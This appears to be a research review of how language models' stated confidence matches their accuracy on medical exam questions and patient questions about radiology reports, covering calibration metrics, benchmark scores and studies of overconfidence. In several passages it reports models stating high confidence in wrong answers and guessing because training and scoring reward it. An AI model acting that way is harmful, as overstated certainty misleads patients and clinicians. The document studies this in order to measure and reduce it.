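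Model A's fault is also easier to fix. If past results show that answers it scores at 95% are right 86% of the time, and those it scores at 80% are right 60% of the time, software can replace the scores with the observed rates. On these 100 answers, that would reduce the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.158. The AUROC would stay at 0.66, since the order of the answers doesn't change. Replacing scores can't help model B, because it gives every answer the same score. The correction works only if new questions resemble the old ones, though, and Boie and colleagues found large differences in calibration between medical specialties.

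Published ECE figures depend on how researchers draw the bins and how many answers they test. Models' confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale, so most bins of equal width can be empty. Bentegeac and colleagues used a variant, adaptive calibration error, which adjusts the bins to where the answers fall. Small samples also inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at around 90% confidence, sorted into five bins of 20. The ECE will average about 0.05 through chance alone. Boie and colleagues tested each model on 100 questions per specialty, so some of the error they measured in any one specialty is probably noise.

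Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for poor calibration. Bentegeac and colleagues call it poor above 0.25, while Boie and colleagues treat 0.10 as a substantial safety problem. Model A, at 0.125, would be a substantial safety problem by Boie's standard but would not count as poor by Bentegeac's.

Exam questions may also be getting too easy for this purpose. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that OpenEvidence's Darwin model got every question right on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. The AUROC cannot be calculated for that result because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

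### Three rates that are easy to confuse

A patient is most at risk from an answer that is both wrong and confident. If "confident" means 90% or more, model A gave ten such answers. This count can be expressed as three quite different percentages, depending on the denominator.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence errors among all answers | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Errors among high-confidence answers | 10 / 70 | 14% |
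| Share of errors that were high-confidence | 10 / 22 | 45% |

A hospital can use the 10% to estimate how many confident errors it will send out. For a patient reading one confident answer, the relevant figure is the 14%, which is the chance that the answer is wrong. Reviewing only the low-confidence answers would miss 45% of the errors.

All three rates depend on the threshold. If the threshold is 75% instead of 90%, every answer from model A counts as confident, and the rates become 22%, 22% and 100%. Model B has no high-confidence errors at the 90% threshold, but only because it never gives a score that high.

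The labels in published studies can be misleading. For GPT-4o, tested in mid-2024, Bentegeac and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 26% for stated confidence, at a threshold of 92%. This is the share of wrong answers that were confident. Only about 5% of the confident answers were wrong. Since GPT-4o got 89% of all the questions right, confident errors made up roughly 3% of all answers.

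The ECE alone does not determine any of these rates. Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. That would follow if the model were always overconfident by ten points and every answer counted as confident. But a model that always gives 60% confidence and is right half the time also has an ECE of 0.10, and it is never confidently wrong. A model with an ECE of 0 can still make confident errors.

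A confidence threshold can also determine which answers a patient sees. If model A withheld every answer below 90% confidence, the error rate among the answers shown would fall from 22% to 14%, but the patient would lose 30 answers, 18 of which were right. Boie and colleagues point out that no single threshold suits every use. Someone who asks what "pleural effusion" means probably wants an answer even at 80% confidence, while someone deciding whether to skip a follow-up scan may be better off not seeing an answer at that level.

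### Why explanations are harder to score than exam answers

A single confidence score for a whole explanation can refer either to the average claim or to the chance that every claim is right. Suppose an explanation makes 12 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.98 to the power of 12, or about 78%. A score of 95% is then underconfident if it refers to the average claim, and badly overconfident if it refers to the whole text. A researcher can split the text into claims and ask for a confidence in each one, but somebody has to decide what counts as a claim. Mistakes also often occur together. For example, a model that misreads the name of a disease will probably get the patient's outlook wrong as well.

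Omissions are a bigger problem, because a missing statement gets no score. A researcher can get around this by listing every finding and qualification in the source report and asking, for each, how sure the model is that the explanation includes it. Paschali and colleagues began their stress test with a similar list, but they used it to grade the summaries, not to measure confidence. Starting from a list works for a rewritten report, but not for an open question such as whether the patient can go on holiday, because no source text lists everything the answer should contain.

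The standard formulas also treat all errors alike. At 95% confidence, leaving out normal lymph nodes adds as much to the Brier score as leaving out a possible cancer. A researcher could give the cancer ten times the weight, but clinicians would first have to agree on that weight, and a different one might change how the models rank.

Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, describe medical fact as sometimes a "grey area", because guidelines change and experts differ. This limits how well calibrated any model can appear. Suppose a model is always right and says 99% each time, but the answer key is wrong for one question in ten. The model will seem right 90% of the time, and so overconfident by nine points. One possible remedy is to score each answer by the share of clinicians who accept it, rather than as right or wrong. The Brier formula works with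 a fraction such as 0.7 in place of 0 or 1, but several clinicians must then review each answer instead of one.

Clinician review is expensive, so researchers look for automatic substitutes. Two older measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), a review of 78 studies, concludes that such measures capture clinical correctness and potential harm poorly. Sentences with opposite meanings can share most of their words, as "the scan can rule out cancer" and "the scan cannot rule out cancer" do.

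An LLM judge can tell those two sentences apart, but it makes its own errors, and these matter more as models improve. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly fails 5% of right ones. Among model A's 70 high-confidence answers, it would flag 8 of the 10 that are wrong and 3 of the 60 that are right, so most of its flags would be correct. If a better model gave 1,000 high-confidence answers, of which only 20 were wrong, the judge would flag 16 of those and 49 right answers. About three quarters of the answers it flagged would then be right. A researcher can correct for this by having clinicians check a sample of the flagged answers and some of the others, but the sample has to be large if real errors are rare.

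### Grading doubt in free text

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, grades models' replies in realistic health conversations. One of its themes is how models respond under uncertainty, including how they express doubt. For each conversation, physicians write criteria that a good reply should meet, such as including a necessary fact or avoiding jargon. A language model, GPT-4.1, then checks the reply against each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

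The criteria below are invented, but they show how this method could grade the plain version of the lung report.

| Criterion | Points | Does the plain version meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the radiologist could not rule out early cancer | +8 | No |
| Gives the recommended repeat scan and its timing | +5 | Yes |
| Describes the spot as probably, not certainly, harmless | +3 | Yes |
| States or implies that the scan ruled out cancer | −8 | Arguable |
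| Expresses doubt about a definite finding, such as the normal lymph nodes | −4 | No |

The plain version earns 8 of 16 points, or 50%. If the judge reads "probably a scar" as ruling out cancer, the score falls to 0.

Such a list addresses several of the problems above, because it penalises omissions, gives serious errors more weight, and can take points off a model that hedges everything. But it measures whether the doubt in the text suits the case in the physicians' opinion, not calibration in the strict sense, which would mean checking whether the model expresses more doubt in the replies it gets wrong.

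In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI lists "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" among the goals of its health work and says that physicians look for replies that sound too confident. Its published scores are much less specific. The newest, for GPT-6 Astra, are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI corrected on 22 September after finding a mistake in its test setup. The table gives length-adjusted scores out of 100, with the unadjusted scores in brackets.

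| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult conversations) | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that at least two physicians validated) | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

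OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On the main test, a reply loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a reply under 2,000 gains points at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1,760 characters, which raised its score by 1.4 points. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra before the adjustment but lower after it.

In an earlier OpenAI chart, GPT-4o (2024) scored 32.0 on the main test and o3 (2025) scored 59.8. Scores have therefore hardly moved since o3, although the earlier figures were apparently not adjusted for length. OpenAI thinks the main test is close to a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where the remaining differences come mostly from the grading. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, but that test is built around clinicians' questions, so it is a less direct guide to how a model talks to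 patients. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, also warns that OpenAI's scores on the Professional version are not comparable with those Anthropic reports for its own models.

All the figures in the table are averages over many kinds of conversation, so they don't show how well GPT-6 Astra responds under uncertainty. An average can also hide a rare but dangerous reply. HealthBench has a separate stress test for this, based on the least helpful response a model gives. OpenAI reported large improvements on it in 2025 but said more work was needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

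## How well does a model's confidence match its accuracy on medical questions, and why is it often too high?

Language models usually state more confidence in their answers to medical exam questions than their accuracy justifies. The gap is tens of percentage points in small or old models, but it had mostly disappeared in the best models of 2025. In most of the models tested, stated confidence was also almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to catch errors. Token probability is better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but a patient using a chatbot doesn't see it. Researchers have several explanations for the overconfidence, but experiments support only parts of them.

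### Twelve models on licensing questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 655 multiple-choice questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965 questions. For each question, the models chose an answer and split 100 percentage points of confidence among the four options. Six of the models show the range of results.

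| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

The last two columns differ by at most 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B (the paper's abstract gives 5.4, for GPT-4o, as the largest gap). Four of the 12 models were slightly *more* confident when wrong, though the difference was statistically significant for only one of them, Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so if they followed a bell curve, its gap of 5.4 points would give an AUROC of roughly 0.6, which is not much better than chance.

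Qwen2-72B is a real example of the pattern shown by the invented model B. Its average confidence, 57.7%, is almost equal to its accuracy, but its confidence scores barely help to identify which answers are wrong.

Omar and colleagues report that less accurate models tended to be more confident in their right answers, with a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and confidence (p = 0.001). But they seem to have counted each model in each specialty as a separate data point, which gives 60 data points from only 12 models. With 12 models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. GPT-4 also goes against the trend, with above-average accuracy (66%) and some of the highest confidence (84%). The best models weren't overconfident in this test, and GPT-4o was underconfident by about 11 points.

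### Token probability separates right from wrong better

Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Token probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers better in all nine models. Using it instead of stated confidence raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, from 0.58 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1-70b and from 0.51 to 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model. Brier scores also improved in every model, though only from 0.10 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

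The AUROC difference is easier to understand as a reviewer's workload. For both token probability and stated confidence, Bentegeac and colleagues picked the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. By their figures, a clinician who checked every GPT-4o answer with a token probability below the threshold would read about 28% of the answers and find 87% of the errors. Using stated confidence, the clinician would read about 38% and find 74%. Both results are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the thresholds on the same questions it used to test them.

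GPT-4o's threshold for token probability rounded to 100%. Answers below it were right only 66% of the time, so a score of 99% could be a warning sign, though patients would not read it that way.

### Two studies from 2026

Boie and colleagues tested newer models on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
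|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Each figure in the table is an average over the 20 specialties. Small samples inflate calibration error, so the true errors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may be lower than those in the table. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but overconfident. Averaged over the six models, calibration error was 0.041 for skin disease, where accuracy was highest, and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where accuracy was lowest. The main results don't include a measure of discrimination, so they don't show whether GPT-5 is less confident on the questions it gets wrong.

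A good model should also become less confident when it has less information. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tried to test this on 500 MedMCQA questions. One experiment added warnings to the prompt, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5%, and GPT-5's from 80.9% to 79.8%. The paper treats these small drops as a failure to register uncertainty, but the questions were still complete and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model had little reason to lower its confidence.

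In their other experiment, which is more informative, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows high-confidence errors, which are wrong answers with confidence above 80%, as a share of all answers.

| Model | Normal: accuracy | Normal: confidence | Normal: high-confidence errors | Answer removed: chose "insufficient information" | Answer removed: confidence | Answer removed: high-confidence errors |
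|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

When the right answer was removed from the options, GPT-5 picked a wrong one about four times in five, more often than GPT-4o did. But its confidence fell by 12 points, and it made fewer than half as many high-confidence errors. The two small open-weight models became more confident.

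The question still included the patient's age, symptoms and lab values, so this did not test missing clinical facts. It also means "insufficient information" was not strictly true, and "none of the above" would have been a fairer option. A model that treated the question as an ordinary exam item might reasonably pick the closest remaining answer. None of these studies removed a lab value or a symptom and checked whether confidence fell.

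All four medical studies include GPT-4o, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the method of measuring confidence matters. When Omar and colleagues had it divide 100% among four options, its average confidence was 63%. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for a single score, it was 91%. Its accuracy was fairly similar in the two studies, at 74% and 78% respectively. The studies used different questions, but that probably doesn't explain a 28-point gap in confidence. Whether GPT-4o is overconfident therefore depends partly on the prompt.

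### Harder questions, and models that reason first

The best evidence on why calibration varies comes from outside medicine. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with an analysis plan registered in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

One of the sets, LifeEval, controls difficulty precisely. The model receives the current age of an American man, such as 25, and predicts the age at which he will die. It then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability was calculated from US government life tables. The models were overconfident on the hard 1-year range, giving an average probability of 34.2% when the real figure was 9.6%. They were underconfident on the easy 20-year range, giving 80.5%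 when the real figure was 92.0%.

Psychologists have long known this hard–easy effect in people. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so as questions get harder, accuracy falls quickly while confidence falls only a little, and the gap widens. The specialty results from Boie and colleagues fit this pattern, although the study did not control for difficulty.

Michael and colleagues used LifeEval to test five models they classed as reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, and six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models were far better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, since the chat group included older and much smaller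 models. Some reasoning models had also probably memorised the life tables. An LLM judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, though the hard–easy effect remained after the researchers excluded all suspect answers.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by varying the amount of reasoning within one model, GPT-5. It used 200 unpublished questions about physical situations, arithmetic, exact words in well-known books and facts that no model could look up. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. Some reasoning seems to help, but going beyond the standard setting may not help further.

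ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including some from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the same generation, scored 0.367. A model that guessed at random and gave 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. A patient on a company's cheaper model may therefore get much worse confidence scores than the company's best results imply.

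Nobody appears to have published a medical calibration test of the leading models released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The medical results from those months concern open-weight models. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found two of them strongly overconfident. A one-parameter correction removed most of the calibration error, but withholding low-confidence answers helped substantially only with the most accurate model. *TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, measured the margin by which each model favoured its chosen answer. The margins for right and wrong answers differed by 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and only 3.1 for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, at similar accuracy. This is probably partly because Qwen3.5's margins all fall in a narrower range.

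### Where the overconfidence comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Confident prose in that text is an obvious suspect, but this stage tends to produce *good* calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for a weak version of this. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \hat{p}(x)$$

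where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a real piece of text $x$. If the model's high probabilities were too high across the board, scaling them all down by the same factor would reduce this average, so training should remove the bias. The paper reprints OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which fit the argument. Before the later stages of training, GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy.

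Confident writing in the training text could still explain why models' *stated* confidence scores are too high. People write "100% sure" when they mean "fairly sure", and Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that models pick up this figurative use of numbers. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these studies tested it by changing the training text.

Even a well-calibrated model makes errors at this stage, because some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model's error rate on patternless facts is at least about as high as the share of them that appear once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A side effect described in one case report might be a medical equivalent.

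Developers then train the model on human preferences: people compare replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. Reinforcement learning, the stage that includes this training, made GPT-4's calibration clearly worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model earns more reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. The GPT-4 result doesn't show that this preference caused the damage, and it covers only one model, from 2023. Given how well some 2025 models did, the damage can evidently be avoided or repaired.

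A third explanation concerns the tests that developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose a stated penalty instead. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

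$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a penalty of three points, for example, it pays to answer only above 75% confidence.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same team measured how caution affects a model's score under ordinary grading. Four leading models answered 4,326 short factual questions. In a second version, each model produced two answers and withheld its reply if they disagreed. This check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. A developer who chose between the two versions of GPT-5 by accuracy alone would keep the one that made about three times as many errors.

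That is good evidence that ordinary scoring favours guessing, but weaker evidence that it caused the models to guess, because the researchers didn't train one model under each scoring rule and compare them. Their claim that developers optimise for these scores throughout development is plausible, and three of the four researchers were working at OpenAI in 2025, so they were well placed to observe the practice. The theory also explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence, because a test that marks only the answer letter doesn't reward a model for reporting 95% confidence in a guess instead of 40%.

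Models are overconfident partly because of how they use the confidence scale. In the chat models that Michael and colleagues tested, 91.4% of the confidence scores on LifeEval were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% in the reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest five moves a score by at most 2.5 points, so it can't produce a nine-point excess, but it does create ties between right and wrong answers, which weakens discrimination. Using only the upper part of the scale does more harm. A model that never goes below 80% is overconfident by at least 30 points on every question it has an even chance of getting right. It is unclear why models avoid lower scores, though the usual suggestion is that they imitate human habits.

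A model's stated confidence can also differ from its token probability. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right answer from the options, Llama-3-8B stated 97% confidence on average, while its token probability for the chosen option averaged 28%. For GPT-4o, the two were close, at 86% and 88%.

Asking a model for an answer and a confidence score together seems to inflate the score. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o (May 2024 version) science questions at nine combinations of subject and level. When it answered each question and rated its confidence, the calibration error averaged about 23 points. When it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right, the error was 18. When it only read the ten questions and estimated how many it could answer, with the answers collected separately, the error was 13.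 So about half the improvement came from asking about ten questions at once, and half from separating the estimate from the answers. The separation didn't always help Claude 3 Sonnet, whose error on college biology, where it was already well calibrated, rose from 4 points to 17.

A model's confidence also depends on the role the prompt gives it. Xu and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence when answering as an "expert" than as a "layman", with similar accuracy. Boie and colleagues told every model that it was an experienced physician, which may have raised the confidence scores they collected.

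### From exam questions to a patient's report

Explaining a medical report relies less on what a model has learned than answering an exam question does, because most of the information needed is in the report. The closest comparison in these studies is a set of reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, which are answered from a passage in the prompt. Most models were underconfident on these questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 98.8% of the time with 82.6% confidence, and OpenAI's o3 was right 97.7% of the time with 75.6% confidence. If explaining a report is similarly easy for a model, its average confidence may well be too low. Explaining a report may be harder, though, because SAT passages contain no medical shorthand and each question lists the right answer among its options.

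Michael and colleagues also had the models check answers instead of producing them. They gave the models a short passage, a question and an answer, told them that the answer was their own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 95.7%, while o3's averaged 53.8%, close to the 52.1% of answers that were correct. A patient who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" is requesting much the same check, and how useful the reply is may depend heavily on the model.

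Multiple-choice tests also simplify scoring. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of small medical image models, points out that multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, while open clinical answers can be partly right. A model that only picks a letter can't leave out a radiologist's doubt about cancer, as the invented lung explanation did, so its exam results can't show how confident it would be while making that mistake.

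Errors are also much rarer in explanations than on exams. The models in these studies got roughly 10% to 50% of the medical questions wrong, while clinicians found clinically significant errors in about 1% of simplified reports. A model could be underconfident on average across a thousand explanations and still give its highest confidence scores to the ten that would mislead a patient. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to collect confidence scores on questions about actual reports.

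## Does a model's confidence warn of errors when it answers questions about a radiology report?

A model's confidence gives only a faint warning of errors, according to what seems to be the only experiment to test this on patient-style questions. Three older models gave nearly every answer a confidence score of 8 or more out of 10, whether it was good or bad. Answers with lower scores contained more errors, but low scores were too rare to catch many. It is also unclear how many of the errors were real, because an LLM judge identified them, and radiologists who checked a sample rejected most of the errors in it.

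### How the experiment worked

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, used 200 real reports from a Boston hospital: 50 each of CT, MRI and ultrasound, 30 X-rays and 20 mammograms. To learn what patients ask, they read 200 Reddit posts by people who had shared their own reports, and sorted the questions into ten kinds. GPT-4o then filled in a template for each kind with terms from each report, such as "Where exactly is the {finding} in my body?" The team reviewed all 2,000 resulting questions with radiologists.

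GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and the July 2025 version of Grok answered every question twice, once from the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added, for a total of 12,000 answers. Before answering, the models had to pick out the relevant passages and explain their reasoning. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each answer 3 (accurate and comprehensive), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 1 (inaccurate or with a clinically significant error). Accuracy in this study means the share of answers graded 3, so a correct but incomplete answer lowers it. Below, "inadequate" means a grade of 1 or 2, and "serious error" means a grade of 1.

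Each question was a single, clearly worded request with no follow-up, and no patient read the answers. The experiment can therefore show whether a confidence score could warn patients of errors, but not whether they would pay attention to it.

### Which questions the models answered badly

| Kind of question | Grok | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a term means | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
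| Anatomy | 98.2% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Whether a finding is incidental | 97.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Recommended follow-up | 95.8% | 96.5% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| Significance and outlook | 93.0% | 94.8% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| Measurements | 93.0% | 91.5% | 87.2% | 90.6% |
| Severity or stage | 94.8% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 90.5% |
| Summary of the whole report | 95.2% | 88.5% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Details of a finding | 91.5% | 89.2% | 68.5% | 83.1% |
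| How sure the radiologist was | 92.0% | 92.5% | 62.3% | 82.3% |

Shin and colleagues conclude that models handle facts well and interpretation badly. In one case, GPT-4o mini correctly explained what an aneurysm is, but when asked where the patient's aneurysm was, it wrongly replied that the report didn't give the location.

Most of the contrast comes from GPT-4o mini, though. Average accuracy across all three models is 16 points lower on questions about the radiologist's certainty than on questions about terminology, but for Grok and Claude alone it is only 6 points lower. GPT-4o mini's most common fault on certainty questions was omission, which the judge found in 30% of its answers. For the invented lung report, an example would be answering "how sure is the radiologist?" with "probably an old scar" and leaving out the possibility of cancer. Newer small models may share the weakness.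 In the stress test by Paschali and colleagues, GPT-5-mini conveyed the right degree of certainty in only about 85% of its summaries after the team swapped terms in the report.

One published example labeled as being about certainty asks where a rib fracture is and how big it is, which fits the template for details of a finding instead. Accuracy was similar for the two kinds of question, so a few misclassified questions would hardly change the result.

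The study also weighted all ten kinds of question equally, although four of them (significance, follow-up, summaries and terminology) made up 76% of the questions on Reddit. Accuracy on those four averaged 92.7%, slightly above the overall 90.9%.

### Testing the headline about confident errors

The models used very little of the confidence scale. Grok rated its confidence at 10 for 69% of its answers, GPT-4o mini at 9 for 84%, and Claude at 9 for 71%. The correlation between a model's confidence and the judge's grade was at most 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

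Shin and colleagues put most emphasis on the serious errors. By their count, confidence was 8 or more for all 7 of Grok's serious errors, 106 of GPT-4o mini's 113 and 16 of Claude's 26, or 88% overall. They call these high-confidence serious errors "silent failures".

The 88% means little on its own, since a model that scored every answer 8 or more would give high scores to all of its errors. The comparison that matters is with the share of *all* answers that scored 8 or more, which two other published rates make it possible to estimate. Claude's inadequate answers with high scores made up 5.7% of all its answers and 5.90% of its high-scoring answers. Both percentages count the same answers, so dividing one by the other gives the share of answers with high scores:

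$$\frac{5.7\%}{5.90\%} \approx 96.6\%$$

About 3.4% of Claude's answers, or roughly 135 out of 4,000, therefore scored below 8. This is an estimate from rounded figures, and the true share could be between about 2.5% and 4.3%. For the other two models, the same calculation gives around 1% or less.

Ten of Claude's 26 serious errors had confidence scores below 8, compared with about one expected if its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy. On these counts, a low score was rare but quite informative, which is nearly the opposite of the headline.

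The serious errors reported for each model sum to 146, but the abstract gives a total of 131, as does the paper's table of errors by kind of question. The table lists 7 for Grok, 108 for GPT-4o mini and only 16 for Claude. If the table is right and 16 of Claude's serious errors had high scores, then all of them did, so low scores gave no warning of them. GPT-4o mini's published error rates support the table. They allow at most six inadequate answers with scores below 8, but if 106 of 113 serious errors had high scores, there would be seven with lower scores. With the table's totals, 129 of the 131 serious errors (98.5%) had high scores, almost exactly the share of high scores among all answers.

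The evidence is firmer for inadequate answers in general, because it doesn't depend on the disputed counts:

- About 20 of Claude's roughly 135 low-scoring answers were inadequate, or 15%, compared with 5.9% of its high-scoring ones.
- Grok's answers were inadequate 4.1% of the time when it gave itself 10 (114 of 2,768) and 7.1% of the time when it gave itself less (88 of 1,232).
- GPT-4o mini's answers were inadequate about 14% of the time at its usual score of 9 and about 26% at all other scores combined.

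So confidence carried some information, though the small correlation makes this easy to miss. When errors are rare, even a useful warning produces a small correlation, and Grok's difference between 4.1% and 7.1% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. Still, the information was too weak to be of much practical use. Checking every Claude answer with confidence below 8 would find about 20 of its 248 inadequate answers. For Grok, a reader who checked every answer with confidence below 10 would read 31% of the answers to find 44% of the inadequate ones.

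*Performance of the Large Language Models*, an exam study from November 2025 that used the same cut-off, shows a similar pattern. Four AI systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, answered 237 questions from the Chinese nurse licensing exam. Only 28 of their 948 answers had a confidence score below 8, and 18 of those 28 (64%) were wrong, compared with 22% of the rest. A low score was a good reason for doubt, but 206 of the 224 wrong answers scored 8 or higher.

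### What the radiologists made of the judge's grades

The confidence results depend on the accuracy of the judge's grades. To check this, three radiologists graded a random sample of 1,200 answers without seeing the judge's grades, and each agreed with the judge on 89% to 90% of the answers. A panel of the same three and a senior colleague then settled the disagreements, this time able to see the judge's grades and reasons.

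| Judge's grade | Answers | Panel: serious error | Panel: ambiguous or incomplete | Panel: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (serious error) | 17 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) | 104 | 0 | 16 | 88 |
| 3 (accurate) | 1,079 | 2 | 10 | 1,067 |

The judge's grade matched the panel's in 90.5% of cases, mostly because both accepted the great majority of answers. They agreed far less about errors. Of the 17 answers the judge graded as serious errors, the panel agreed on only 3 and rated 11 fully accurate. Overall, the panel found 2.8% of the answers inadequate, compared with 10.1% for the judge.

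The models were therefore probably much more accurate than the study's main figures suggest, and many of the 129 serious errors with high confidence scores may not have been serious errors. Five serious errors in 1,200 answers would mean about 50 in the full 12,000, although with so few cases the real number could plausibly be between 16 and 116. The published figures don't show how confident the models were in those errors.

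The judge also missed two of the five serious errors the panel found in the sample, grading those answers as fully accurate. Shin and colleagues call its critical miss rate negligible, at 0.17%, but that rate is the two misses divided by all 1,200 answers rather than by the five serious errors.

The radiologists initially disagreed on 65 cases. After they read the judge's reasons, their agreement rose from 0.126 to 0.846, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they adopted the judge's grade in about 90% of these cases. In one case, GPT-4o mini's answer to the patient was that there were "no serious fractures", although the report described four broken ribs and a dislocated hip. Two of the three radiologists had originally graded this answer as accurate, and all three changed their grade to 1.

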